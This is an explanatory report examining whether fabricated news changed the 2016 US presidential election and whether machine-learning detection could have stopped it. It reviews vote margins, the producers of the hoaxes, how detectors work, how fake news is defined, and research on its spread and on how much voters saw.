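# Fake News in the 2016 US Presidential Election and What Machine-Learning Detection Could Have Changed

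## The claim about 2016 and the ideas needed to judge it

During the 2016 US presidential campaign, websites that imitated news outlets published invented stories about the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, and the Democratic candidate, Hillary Clinton. Facebook users shared many of these stories, and most of the popular ones praised Trump or attacked Clinton. After Trump won on 8 November, many commentators linked his victory to these stories. Hughes and Waismel-Manor, in *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election* (2021), write that it became "almost a truism" that Trump would have lost without fake news. A further claim was that software able to recognise such stories could have stopped them and so changed the result.

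"Fake news" is a loose phrase that people also apply to propaganda, satire and honest mistakes. In the narrow sense it means a fabricated story, a news-style article that is intentionally and verifiably false. With that meaning, the full claim is a chain, and it fails if any link fails:

1. Fabricated stories circulated widely before the election.
2. Voters saw them.
3. Some of those voters changed their vote, or their decision to vote at all, because of what they saw.
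4. Enough of these people lived in the pivotal states of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to reverse the result there.
5. A detector could have found the stories in time.
6. Acting on its findings, by removing the stories or showing them to fewer people, would have prevented enough of the exposure.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the six links in this chain, given the ones before it, should be only about 26% sure of the whole (0.8^6). The chain also contains two separate questions, whether fake news changed the outcome and whether detection could have changed what fake news did. A good detector might have cut exposure sharply even if fake news did not decide the election, and fake news might have decided it through stories that no software would have caught before people voted.

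### The result in votes

Clinton won the popular vote with 65,853,516 votes (48.18%) to Trump's 62,984,825 (46.09%), according to the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017). But the Electoral College chooses the president, and nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins it. Trump needed 270 electoral votes and received 304 to Clinton's 227, according to the National Archives' *2016 Electoral College Results*, and narrow wins in three states gave him that majority.

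| State | Electors | Trump | Clinton | Trump's margin | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 16 | 2,279,543 | 2,268,839 | 10,704 | 0.22 |
| Pennsylvania | 20 | 2,970,733 | 2,926,441 | 44,292 | 0.72 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 1,405,284 | 1,382,536 | 22,748 | 0.76 |

The margins here are the difference between the official vote counts, divided by all votes cast in the state. The FEC's *2016 Electoral Vote Distribution* gives 0.23 for Michigan and 0.77 for Wisconsin, the results of subtracting rounded percentages.

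The three margins total 77,744 votes, out of about 13.9 million cast in those states. Clinton needed all three states. Trump carried states with 306 electors (two in Texas then voted for other people), so without Michigan and Pennsylvania he would still have carried states with exactly 270. The claim therefore requires an effect large enough to reverse the result in each of the three states.

A margin this thin makes it easier for the claim to be true, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Anything that swayed a few tens of thousands of people in the right places was decisive in the same sense that fake news would have been.

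### Who made the stories, and why

The biggest fabricated story of the campaign was that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. It began in July 2016 on WTOE 5 News, a site posing as a local television station that described itself in small print as a "fantasy news website". Evon (2016), in *Did Pope Francis Shock World by Endorsing Donald Trump for President?*, debunked it for the fact-checking site Snopes on 10 July. In late September another site, Ending the Fed, ran the hoax under the same headline. BuzzFeed News found that the original had drawn over 100,000 shares, reactions and comments on Facebook (together, "engagement") and the copy close to a million. The July fact-check and BuzzFeed's tracing make it unlikely that the story originated in the Macedonian town of Veles, where Hughes and Waismel-Manor place its origin, though sites there did run versions of it.

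Ending the Fed belonged to Ovidiu Drobota, a Romanian student in his early twenties. According to the BuzzFeed analysis cited in Romania Insider's *24-year Romanian runs one of the top pro-Trump propaganda sites* (2016), his site published four of the ten false election stories with the most engagement, and those four drew about 2,953,000 engagements in the three months before the vote. The Washington Post's top four election stories drew about 2,774,000. Drobota admitted that he made good profits but said his motive was political. He liked Trump and thought he "could play a part in helping him win", as quoted in PressOne's *Romanian Website Owner Involved in the 'Fake News' Scandal* (2016). He also said he had not known the stories were false when he published them.

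A second hoax appeared on the Denver Guardian, a website that looked like a city newspaper. It reported that an FBI agent suspected of leaking Clinton's emails had died in an apparent murder-suicide. Snopes found no truth in the story, and no such newspaper existed. An NPR reporter traced the site to Jestin Coler, a registered Democrat in a Los Angeles suburb who managed about 25 web domains. His team had planted the link in pro-Trump groups, and he said "the people wanted to hear this." According to KQED's *NPR Reporter Tracked Down a Fake-News Creator; Here's What She Learned*, Facebook users shared the story more than half a million times, and Coler said the site got 1.6 million views in ten days.

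Paul Horner, another American, had been writing hoaxes for years and considered himself a satirist. He made up a story about a protester paid $3,500 to demonstrate against Trump and posted a fake advertisement to support it. Trump's campaign manager passed the story on as fact. Horner said that he hated Trump. In a Washington Post interview reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook fake-news writer*, he also said that he was making about $10,000 a month from Google's advertising service and that right-wing Republicans clicked on advertisements more than anyone else.

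The journalist Subramanian reported at least 100 pro-Trump websites in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia. A 19-year-old there told the BBC, in *The city getting rich from fake news*, that he copied articles, mostly from right-wing American sites, gave them catchier headlines, paid Facebook to show them to Trump supporters and collected the advertising money. He made about 1,800 euros in a month, while the average monthly salary in the town was 350 euros. He said teenagers in Veles "don't care how Americans vote".

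The people behind the Veles sites were not all bored, apolitical teenagers. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018), a joint investigation by several newsrooms, traced the town's first US politics site to Trajche Arsov, a libertarian lawyer who registered it with his brother in September 2015 and later worked with two American publishers. The reporters found no evidence tying the Veles sites to a Russian operative who had visited the country that year. Most of those who copied Arsov do seem to have wanted money, and Hughes and Waismel-Manor reached the same view after interviewing operators in the town.

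Several of these producers tried writing for liberal readers and gave up. Coler's writers found that liberals debunked a hoax within the first couple of comments. Arsov counted ten conservative Facebook groups for every liberal one. In Veles, advertisements against Clinton earned more than advertisements against Trump. If these accounts are right, the stories leaned towards Trump because his supporters were already the most eager readers, which matters a good deal in judging whom the stories could have persuaded.

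### What people said about the effect

Horner made the boldest claim, telling the Post, "I think Trump is in the White House because of me." Later in the same interview, when asked whether he had personally helped to elect Trump, he said that he didn't know. An NPR report on his death, WLRN's *Paul Horner, Fake News Purveyor Who Claimed Credit For Trump's Win* (2017), called his influence difficult to gauge. Coler thought that fake news had not swayed the election and that Clinton had been a poor candidate. The Macedonian operators also doubted that they had made any difference, according to Global Voices' *Trump Propagandists From Macedonia Shy Away From His Victory* (2016). One exception was Mirko Ceselkoski, who taught many of them internet marketing. He calls himself the man who helped Trump win, and he sells a course for $797. All these people could see their clicks and advertising income,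 but not whether they had changed any votes.

Clinton spoke of an "epidemic of malicious fake news and false propaganda" at a ceremony in the Capitol on 8 December 2016, according to a Reuters report in The Fiscal Times, *Clinton calls 'fake news' a threat to U.S. democracy*. The Washington Times (2016) noted at the time that she had not specifically blamed bogus stories for her defeat, but later retellings sometimes treat the remark as her explanation for it.

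Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has held three positions. Two days after the election he called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the vote in any way. In an interview that Poynter (2016) transcribed, he argued that such stories were a very small part of what people saw, that voters decide from lived experience, and that there was no reason to expect fake news on one side only. The third reason is weak, given what the producers of fake news said about their customers. The first is stronger but not conclusive, because a tiny fraction of Facebook's content is still a great many stories, and the margin in Michigan was also tiny.

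In September 2017 Zuckerberg wrote that "crazy" had been dismissive and that he regretted it. He did not concede the point, but argued that Facebook's broader impact, such as letting candidates speak to voters directly and helping people to vote, had "played a far bigger role" (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg explains post-election comments he now 'regrets'*, 2017). Axios' *Zuckerberg on Rogan* (2025) reported that by January 2025 he was saying that he and others at the company had been wrong to accept the idea that misinformation swung the election. Hughes and Waismel-Manor cite some scholars who think it likely that disinformation tipped the result and others who think it unlikely.

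### Why an association is not yet a cause

Suppose a survey finds that people who believed the story of the dead FBI agent voted for Trump far more often than people who did not believe it. We would see this association if the story had changed votes, but it could also appear without the story changing any.

Suppose that half of 1,000 voters already dislike Clinton. In that half, 60% believe the story and 90% vote for Trump. In the other half, 10% believe the story and 10% vote for Trump. Within each half, believers and non-believers vote for Trump at the same rate, because the story changes no one's vote. Overall, however, 275 of the 350 believers (79%) vote for Trump, compared with 225 of the 650 non-believers (35%). This gap of 44 percentage points arises because prior dislike of Clinton makes people more likely both to believe the story and to vote for Trump.

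Researchers call this confounding, which means that a third factor makes two things occur together without either causing the other. Causation can also run the other way, as when someone decides to support Trump first, then joins a Facebook group of his supporters and sees the stories there. A causal claim requires comparing what people did with what the same people would have done had they never seen the story. Nobody can observe the latter directly, but experimenters can approximate it by randomly choosing who sees a story, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Nobody ran such an experiment on the voters of 2016, so studies of that election have to measure prior attitudes and adjust for them as well as they can.

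### What a detector does

The software in the second half of the claim is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign new items to classes, here "fake" and "not fake". Spam filters are a familiar example. To build a classifier for news, people first read a few thousand articles and label each one as fake or not fake. These labeled articles are the training examples. The program then finds features that occur more often with one label than the other, perhaps the word "shocks" in a headline or a web address first used that month. It scores each new article and flags those above some threshold.

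Such a program learns what fabricated stories have tended to look like. It does not check facts, such as whether the Pope endorsed a candidate, so its classifications can be no better than the labels it was trained on. Ceselkoski told Hughes and Waismel-Manor that a successful page should be "80% truth, 20% not truth". Labelling every article on a page like that as fake would be wrong four times out of five, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to reproduce those errors.

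Timing also matters, and it differed between the two hoaxes. Snopes had published its verdict on the Pope story more than two months before Ending the Fed reused the headline, so a search for matching headlines would have caught the copy without machine learning. The Denver Guardian's only news story was the fake one, so there was no earlier record by which to judge the site.

Three numbers describe how well a classifier does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are fake. If the classifier flags 90 of the fakes, its detection rate is 90%. If it also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine articles, its false-positive rate is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged articles that are fake, is then about 15%, because only 90 of the 585 flagged articles are fake. Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of all the articles that are fake, is only 1%. If half the articles were fake, the same detection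 and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 95%.

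## Deciding what counts as fake news and counting its spread

The 1% base rate in the last example was made up. To find a real figure for 2016, researchers first have to decide what to count, and they have done this in two ways. Some count only individual stories that someone has checked and found false. Others count every article from sites they label untrustworthy, meaning sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial checks. Depending on whose list of sites they use, researchers can conclude from the same tweets that fake news made up 2% or 40% of shared news links.

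### Stories or publishers

*Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) labels individual stories. It uses the narrow definition above and adds the condition that the article could mislead readers. Labeling stories fits the claim about 2016, which is about invented stories such as the Pope's endorsement, and readers can check each label against the fact-check behind it. However, the count leaves out fabricated stories that no fact-checker looked at.

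Labelling publishers solves that problem. A list of a few hundred sites is enough to classify millions of links, including links to stories that nobody checked. There is also a principled reason to label publishers. Lazer, Baum and colleagues, quoted in *Higher Ground?* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020), hold that the publisher's intent and way of working define fake news more than any single article does. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (Bovet and Makse, 2018) adds that a reader who follows a link to a true article on a fake news site will find false ones around it.

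If every article from a listed fake news site counts as fake, some true articles do too. Allcott and Gentzkow took a random sample of articles from 65 sites that others had listed as fake news sites, and judged just under 55% of the articles false. They called an article false if a fact-checker or mainstream outlet had refuted it, or if no other site had covered a claim that would have been big news if true.

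The two methods give different answers in awkward cases:

| Case | Labelling stories | Labelling publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Satire that readers take as fact | Fake, if it could mislead | Depends on how the list classes the site |
| Slanted but true report | Not fake | Fake, if the site is on the list |
| Politician's false statement | Not fake, because it is not a news article | Not fake, if a mainstream outlet reports it |
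| True article on an untrustworthy site | Not fake | Fake |

Satire is the hardest material to classify. Allcott and Gentzkow count the Pope story as fake news because the story itself carried no notice that it came from a fantasy site. They leave out sites that are well known as satire, such as The Onion. The Burrard Street Journal is harder to place. Its story that President Obama would refuse to leave office if Trump won drew nearly 380,000 engagements on Facebook. BuzzFeed News treated the story as fake, while the site's publisher said that it was satire and that he made no secret of it. A publisher-level count requires the same judgement, but whoever drew up the list of publishers has already made it for each site as a whole.

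Politicians' statements are a bigger omission. Allcott and Gentzkow collected verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact but excluded those on statements by presidential candidates, which made up most of them. A publisher-level count also misses politicians' false statements, since an outlet that quotes one accurately has published a true article. Leaving these statements out is reasonable for testing a claim about hoax stories, but it means the counts below cover only part of the false information that voters met in 2016, and perhaps not the largest part.

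### Counting false stories

The best-known count, BuzzFeed News' *Viral fake election news outperformed real news on Facebook*, appeared on 16 November 2016, eight days after the election. It compared the 20 false election stories that had the most Facebook engagement between August and election day with the top 20 election stories from 19 major news sites. The false stories drew 8,711,000 engagements, 18% more than the real stories' 7,367,000. All but three of the false stories openly favoured Trump or attacked Clinton. Earlier that year, the major outlets' top stories had drawn considerably more engagement than the false ones.

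The headline doesn't show that fake news got more engagement than real news overall, because it compares only the top 20 stories of each kind. Suppose the 19 outlets published another 20,000 election articles in those three months, averaging 1,000 engagements each, and there were also 500 smaller false stories averaging 5,000 each. These would add 20 million engagements to the total for real news and 2.5 million to the total for fake news. Real news would then lead by about 27 million to 11 million, even though the top 20 false stories got more engagement than the top 20 real ones. The added figures are invented, but the actual totals very likely leaned the same way. A Facebook spokesman told BuzzFeed that the top stories were "a tiny fraction of the total", and BuzzFeed News accepted that large news sites get more engagement overall.

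Ranking individual links also favours hoaxes. When something real happens, dozens of outlets cover it and the engagement is split between their articles, whereas a hoax may exist at only one or two addresses. Engagement also includes comments, so a user who wrote "this is nonsense" under the Pope story added to its score.

Some of the labels are also debatable. Allcott and Gentzkow took 21 stories from BuzzFeed's list and found that Snopes had checked 12 of them, rating nine "false", one "mostly false", one "mixture" and one "unproven". A research note, *The scale of Facebook's problem depends upon how fake news is classified* (2020), applied BuzzFeed's approach to the 2020 campaign. It found that the problem had grown since 2016 under BuzzFeed's classification but was smaller under a stricter definition of false news.

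Allcott and Gentzkow built a larger database of 156 false stories from the last three months of the campaign. Snopes supplied 138, PolitiFact 13 and BuzzFeed 21, with some stories appearing on more than one list. They looked up how often Facebook users had shared each story. The 115 stories that favoured Trump had 30.3 million shares, and the 41 that favoured Clinton had 7.6 million. Pro-Trump stories averaged about 263,000 shares each, compared with 185,000 for pro-Clinton stories.

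The overlap between the three organisations' lists suggests that the database lacks many false election stories. Snopes had 12 of the 21 stories on BuzzFeed's list (57%) but only 4 of PolitiFact's 13 (31%). If Snopes caught false election stories in general at similar rates, its 138 stories came from a total of roughly 240 to 450. This estimate is crude, because the numbers are small and it assumes that each organisation chose its stories independently, which is doubtful. The database probably lacks a smaller proportion of the shares than of the stories, because BuzzFeed looked for the most popular stories.

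The share counts also have problems. In the working-paper version, Allcott and Gentzkow say they added up the shares for every web address carrying a story that had more than 1,000 shares, which is sensible for a hoax like the Pope story that several sites ran. But they did this in early December, so the figures include some weeks after the vote. Some of the rumours on Snopes were images with no web address. For these, they estimated shares from the popularity of the Snopes fact-check, using a relationship that explained only 17% of the variation among stories where they had both numbers. They also ran a survey because shares don't measure views.

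The four-to-one tilt towards Trump is among stories that fact-checkers labelled false, and Allcott and Gentzkow give three possible explanations for it. There may really have been more pro-Trump fake news, people may have sent more right-leaning claims to the fact-checkers, or the fact-checkers may have judged right-leaning claims more harshly. BuzzFeed's list leans the same way, and its reporters searched by engagement rather than by fact-check. But they also searched the Macedonian sites, which they already knew to be pro-Trump. The best evidence that the tilt is real is probably the producers' experience that liberal hoaxes didn't make money.

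If it is real, there are three possible explanations. Republicans had lost more trust in the mainstream media, so they may have looked elsewhere for news. The stories that favoured Trump may have been more compelling, given the two candidates. Or Republicans may be more inclined to enjoy or believe fake news. Allcott and Gentzkow doubt this last explanation, because earlier studies had found people on the left and right equally prone to conspiratorial thinking.

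### Counting links to untrustworthy sites

Bovet and Makse, two physicists, judged publishers rather than individual articles. They collected 171 million English-language tweets posted between 1 June and election day that mentioned Trump or Clinton, 30.7 million of which linked to a news outlet. To classify the outlets, they used OpenSources, a public list by a team under Melissa Zimdars, a communication scholar at Merrimack College. They reported that 25% of the links led to "either fake or extremely biased news".

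Most of the 25% belongs to the "extremely biased" class, though people sometimes quote the whole figure as the share of fake news on Twitter. Bovet and Makse use that class for sites that distort facts or present opinion as fact but don't necessarily make anything up. Their "fake news" class is for sites that consistently publish fabricated news or conspiracy theories.

| Class of site | Sites | Tweets with links | Share of tweets | Tweets per user |
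|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 16 | 2,991,073 | 10% | 14.6 |
| Extremely biased, right | 17 | 3,969,639 | 13% | 13.5 |
| Extremely biased, left | 7 | 609,503 | 2% | 6.1 |
| All other news outlets | 77 | 23,206,630 | 75% | 3.7 to 9.7, by type of outlet |

Breitbart News alone accounts for 1.8 million of these tweets, nearly a quarter of the total for the top three rows. People of different politics disagree about whether it belongs in a count of fake news.

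The 10% counts links to fake news sites, and not every article on those sites was false. If about 55% of the linked articles were false, as in Allcott and Gentzkow's sample from a different set of sites, then between 5% and 6% of all the links counted led to a false article. The true figure could be higher, since people may well share the false articles on such sites more than the others. Fewer people were involved than the number of tweets suggests, because users who linked to fake news sites did so about 15 times each on average, compared with about six times for users who linked to centrist outlets. The share of fake and extremely biased news falls from 25% to 12% when counted by users instead of tweets.

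Bovet and Makse also ran what they call a causal analysis. The term is easy to misread because they tested for Granger causality, which means that earlier changes in one series help to predict later changes in another. Their groups were the 100 most influential spreaders of each kind of news and the supporters of each candidate, whom they identified from the content of their tweets. For each group, they counted tweets in 15-minute steps over the five months and removed the daily rhythm and long-term trend. They then tested whether a burst of activity in one group helped to predict activity in another over the next four and a half hours, after accounting for the other groups' activity.

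Bursts of tweeting by the top spreaders of centrist and left-leaning news tended to come before bursts by Clinton's supporters. The top spreaders of fake news instead tended to follow Trump's supporters. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of usual variation) in tweeting by Trump's supporters predicted a later rise of 0.10 standard deviations among these spreaders, while the predicted effect in the other direction was only 0.009. Bovet and Makse conclude that the fake news spreaders were following the activity of Trump's supporters, not driving it.

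This fits the producers' description of an audience that was already keen. But the method can't rule out a common cause outside Twitter, such as a television report that reached one group slightly before the other, and Bovet and Makse say that "causal" applies only within the system they studied. More importantly, the analysis measures effects on the number of tweets, so it would miss someone who stayed at home on election day because of a hoax but never tweeted about it. The users it covers also weren't typical voters, since 64% favoured Clinton and only 28% Trump.

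### How much depends on the list

Bovet and Makse relied on one list of sites. Bozarth and colleagues compared five, which came from Zimdars (786 sites), the website Media Bias/Fact Check (1,183), PolitiFact (327), the news site Daily Dot (175), and the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (673). Researchers had used these lists in more than 20 studies, sometimes to train classifiers. Together, the lists contain 1,884 different sites. Close to half appear on only one list, and 5.7% appear on all five.

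Bozarth and colleagues measured how far two lists agree by dividing the number of sites on both by the number on at least one. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no sites in common. The lowest score was 0.08, for Media Bias/Fact Check and the Daily Dot. The highest was 0.48, for PolitiFact's list and the economists' list. The economists had built theirs partly from PolitiFact's, which would have raised the score. For most of the lists, it is hard to find out how the compilers chose or checked the sites. The Daily Dot's list had 98 sites in late 2016 and 25 by mid-2017, and later grew to 175, without any explanation.

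The team then applied every list to the same set of about a million tweets with news links. These came from a daily sample of tweets that mentioned Trump or Clinton between December 2015 and the end of 2016. The team measured prevalence as links to fake news sites divided by links to fake and mainstream sites combined. Prevalence ranged from 1.3% to 43.7%, depending on the list and definition. The share of users who had posted at least one link to a fake news site ranged from 3.9% to 55.7%.

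Most of this gap comes from sites of "mixed" factual quality, which publish both accurate material and false or misleading material. When Bozarth and colleagues left these sites out, the highest estimate fell to 20.1%. Mixed sites have such a large effect because they are popular. Each drew an average of 700 to 2,400 tweets in the sample, depending on the list, compared with 150 to 660 for a mainstream outlet. Grinberg and colleagues, who studied exposure to fake news on Twitter, avoid part of the problem by dividing sites into three classes instead of grouping them all together.

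Some findings hold whichever list one uses. With every combination of a fake news list and a mainstream list, the share of fake news rose during the general election campaign. On every fake news list, about 10% of the sites' articles were about Clinton's emails, twice the proportion in mainstream news. So researchers can say with some confidence when fake news increased and what it was about, but not how much there was. An estimate of the percentage of 2016 news that was fake is close to meaningless unless it comes with the list and the treatment of mixed sites.

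### Whether false stories spread further and faster

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced how individual claims investigated by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. Their unit is the cascade, an original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it. If ten people post the same rumour independently, they start ten cascades. The data held about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people. Politics was the largest topic, with about 45,000 cascades.

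False claims spread more than true ones on every measure. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False political news spread faster and further than other false news. The people who spread false claims had fewer followers on average, so popular accounts don't explain the difference. After adjusting for differences between the accounts, Vosoughi and colleagues found that a false claim was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Removing automated accounts from the data did not change the main results.

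They suggest that novelty is part of the reason, though they don't claim that it causes retweets. False claims differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

"News" in this study means any claim made on Twitter, including a photo or a single sentence, so it covers much more than fabricated news articles. The true claims are also unusual, because sites like Snopes mostly check a true story when people have begun to doubt it, and they seldom check ordinary news reports. To test whether this selection affected the results, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered. The results were nearly identical. But this sample also consisted of rumours, so the finding is best read as a comparison of false rumours with true ones. It is little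 evidence of how a hoax would spread compared with an ordinary report in the New York Times.

Juul and Ugander reanalysed the pattern in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021). Larger cascades usually have longer chains and more people at each step. False cascades were larger, so their size alone might have explained why they were deeper and broader. When the two researchers compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. The same method still found differences in shape between videos, images, news and petitions, so it can detect such differences.

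The remaining explanation is that people pass on false claims more readily. Juul told Stanford News that fake news "spreads person to person at a higher rate" (*The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, 2021). A modest difference in this rate can have a large effect. If each person who shares a claim leads on average to R further people sharing it, and R is below 1, the expected size of the cascade is 1/(1 − R). That is 2 people when R is 0.5, and 6.7 when R is 70% higher, at 0.85. A false story can therefore reach several times as many people as a true one without travelling through the network in any special way, so the shape of a cascade would be little help in telling the two apart.

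The question remains partly open because *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), which examined single retweets instead of whole cascades, still found differences between true and false rumours after controlling for cascade size. False rumours drew more retweets, and the gap widened further down the chain.

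## Measuring how much of it voters saw

Shares, retweets and comments record what people did with a story, but people often scroll through a feed without doing anything. Even a perfect count of shares would therefore not measure how many voters saw the story about the Pope's supposed endorsement of Trump.

Share counts can understate or overstate how many voters saw a story. One share by somebody with 2,000 friends may show a story to hundreds of people who never react to it. But the 10,000 members of a Facebook group for Trump supporters could all share a hoax with one another and reach nobody outside the group. The counts also include shares by people abroad. Facebook could have settled much of this from its records of what appeared in users' feeds, but those records aren't public, so researchers have had to use website visits, people's memories, browsing histories and the contents of Twitter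 feeds.

### Visits per share and visits to the sites

Allcott and Gentzkow made three estimates, each an average over the 248 million adults in the United States. The first starts from the 38 million Facebook shares of the false stories in their database. To convert shares into visits, they needed to know how many visits each share produces, and there was little evidence on this. The ticketing company Eventbrite had reported 14 visits per share for its event links. A blog post gave the same ratio for a set of top-performing Facebook stories, and a study of the Chinese social network Renren found 3 to 8 views per share for videos.

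Allcott and Gentzkow took 20 visits per share as the upper end of the plausible range, which gives 760 million visits, or about three per adult. The estimate falls to about two per adult with 14 visits per share, and to about one for every two adults with 3. None of these ratios comes from data on fake news, and people may well share a headline as striking as the Pope's endorsement without opening the article.

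The second estimate uses web traffic data from the company Alexa, which recorded 159 million visits to 65 fake news sites between late October and late November 2016, or 0.64 per adult. The leading news sites had about 3 billion visits in the same month. Only about 55% of the articles sampled from the fake news sites were false, so visits to false articles may have been nearer 0.35 per adult.

The two estimates cover different things, so it isn't surprising that they differ. The first covers stories that fact-checkers examined over three months, with shares counted up to early December. The second covers a single month, part of it after the vote, and leaves out anyone browsing on a phone. Both leave out people who saw a headline in their feed but didn't click on it, and these people probably outnumbered those who did.

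### Testing memory with invented headlines

The third estimate relies on what people remembered, so it can include headlines they never clicked on. In the week of 28 November, Allcott and Gentzkow surveyed 1,208 adults online and weighted the answers to match the adult population. They showed each person 15 headlines and asked which ones they recalled seeing "reported or discussed" before the election. Some headlines were true, and some came from fake stories that had circulated. The researchers made up three more and searched Google to check that no such stories existed.

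On average, 15% of people said they recalled a fake headline that had circulated, but 14% said they recalled an invented one that never had. People seem to assume that they have come across a claim if it sounds plausible. If the invented headlines were as plausible as the circulated ones, the 14% measures false memory, and only the difference between the two rates reflects stories that people saw and remembered.

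The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Before rounding, the difference between the two recall rates is 1.2 percentage points.
2. The fake stories in the survey had an average of 386,000 Facebook shares each. Dividing 0.012 by 0.386 gives about 0.03 remembered stories per adult for every million shares.
3. The whole database had 38 million shares, and 38 × 0.03 gives 1.14 remembered stories per adult.

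Without the invented headlines, the same calculation would have used 15% and given nearly 15 stories per adult. Any survey that only asks people whether they saw a fake story has this problem.

The corrected estimate is still very uncertain. Allcott and Gentzkow could rule out a difference of more than 2.9 percentage points, which would correspond to just under three stories per adult. If the margin of error is symmetric, the range also includes zero. The survey is good evidence that the average adult did not remember dozens of these stories, but it can't establish whether the average was one or zero.

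The result also depends on the invented headlines being comparable to the real hoaxes. Allcott and Gentzkow chose them after a pilot survey in which people found them about as believable as the lesser-known fake stories. If the real hoaxes were harder to believe than the invented ones, they would have produced fewer false memories, and true exposure would be higher than the estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because the better-known fake headlines in the survey came from newspaper articles about fake news published in mid-November, and some people may have been remembering those articles. Nor can any survey count a story that someone saw in October but had forgotten by the end of November.

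### Following what people opened

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, used browsing records instead of relying on people's memory. The records came from 2,525 American adults on a panel run by the polling company YouGov, who had agreed to install software that logs the web pages they visit. The records covered laptop and desktop browsing from 7 October to 14 November 2016, and YouGov also surveyed these adults about politics in late October. The researchers looked for visits to 490 untrustworthy sites.

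An estimated 44.3% of adults opened at least one article on such a site (95% confidence interval 40.8% to 47.7%). On average, these articles made up 5.9% of what people read on news sites. The average visit to one lasted 64 seconds, compared with 42 seconds on ordinary news sites, so people weren't just clicking by accident and leaving.

The audience leaned heavily towards Trump. Among his supporters, 57% visited at least one untrustworthy conservative site, and such sites supplied 11% of their online news. Among Clinton's supporters, 28% visited one, but the sites supplied only 0.8% of their online news.

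Guess and colleagues also ranked people by how conservative their overall online reading was and divided them into tenths. The most conservative tenth read an average of 91 articles from untrustworthy conservative sites in under six weeks, and the next tenth read 25. This fifth of the public accounted for 62% of all visits to untrustworthy sites. These readers also read ordinary news, and the people who read the most ordinary news were the most likely to visit untrustworthy sites.

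Facebook was an important route to untrustworthy sites. The browsing software didn't record where each visit came from, so the researchers checked whether Facebook was among the last three pages a person had opened in the 30 seconds before the visit. Facebook appeared before 15.1% of articles on untrustworthy sites and 5.9% of articles on ordinary news sites. Google appeared before 3.3% of the untrustworthy articles and 6.2% of the ordinary ones. Webmail such as Gmail appeared before 9.5% of the untrustworthy articles, so email was a bigger route than most accounts of 2016 suggest.

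The 15.1% is probably too low, because people often open a link in a new tab and read it a few minutes later, and the software didn't track phones. Allcott and Gentzkow, using Alexa's figures for their own list of sites, put the share of visits from all social media at 42%. Heavy Facebook users were much more likely to visit untrustworthy sites. Among Trump supporters, 74% of the third who used Facebook most visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 40% of the third who used it least. This gap can't all be attributed to Facebook, because people who are interested in politics may both spend more time there and look for partisan news elsewhere.

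Fact-checks hardly reached these readers. About a quarter of adults visited a fact-checking site during the period, as did fewer than half of those who had visited an untrustworthy site. The researchers matched some articles to the fact-checks that had found them false. Of the 111 people who read one of these articles, three read its fact-check.

### Why an earlier draft gave lower figures

News reports and later papers often cite different numbers from the same research: that about one in four Americans visited a fake news site, and that such sites made up 2.6% of news reading. Those figures come from a draft, *Selective Exposure to Misinformation* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2018), which covers the same 2,525 people over the same dates and gives the share of adults who visited a fake news site as 27.4%.

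The difference comes from the list of sites. In the draft, a site counted only if it had published at least two of the false stories in Allcott and Gentzkow's database and at least 80% of its false stories favoured the same candidate. The researchers also removed any site that an earlier study had classed as an established source of political news. This was meant to isolate new sites that appeared around the election, and it left 92. The published version uses a much longer list, compiled by Grinberg and colleagues for their Twitter study, that includes older partisan sites with a record of publishing falsehoods.

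The lower figures therefore come closer to measuring exposure to fabricated stories, and the higher ones to measuring exposure to unreliable news more broadly, but neither set counts false articles. Guess and colleagues report that more than 93% of the articles fact-checkers examined from the longer list were found to be false, but fact-checkers pick articles that look suspicious. The 55% in Allcott and Gentzkow's random sample is a better guide to what a visitor would typically have found, although it comes from a different list.

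The choice of list changes the amount of reading even more than the number of readers. In the draft, the average adult opened 5.45 articles on fake news sites, 5.00 of them on pro-Trump sites. For the longer list, *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) reports an average of 32 visits per visitor in 2016, or about 14 per adult when the 56% who made none are included.

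### Reconstructing Twitter feeds

Browsing records miss links that people see but don't click. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, tried to measure which links appeared in people's feeds. They took about two million voter registration records and searched Twitter for accounts with the same name in the same state, using only names that were unique in that state. This gave them 16,442 accounts belonging to registered voters. The group was close to a Pew Research Center sample of voters on Twitter in age, sex and race, but had slightly more Democrats.

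The researchers couldn't see these people's screens, so they reconstructed the feeds. They listed the accounts each person followed, found those accounts' tweets in a 10% sample of all tweets, and multiplied the count by ten. They kept only political tweets with a link to an outside website. Between 1 August and 6 December 2016, the 16,442 voters had over 640 million potential exposures to such links. The exposures are "potential" because people may not see every tweet from the accounts they follow.

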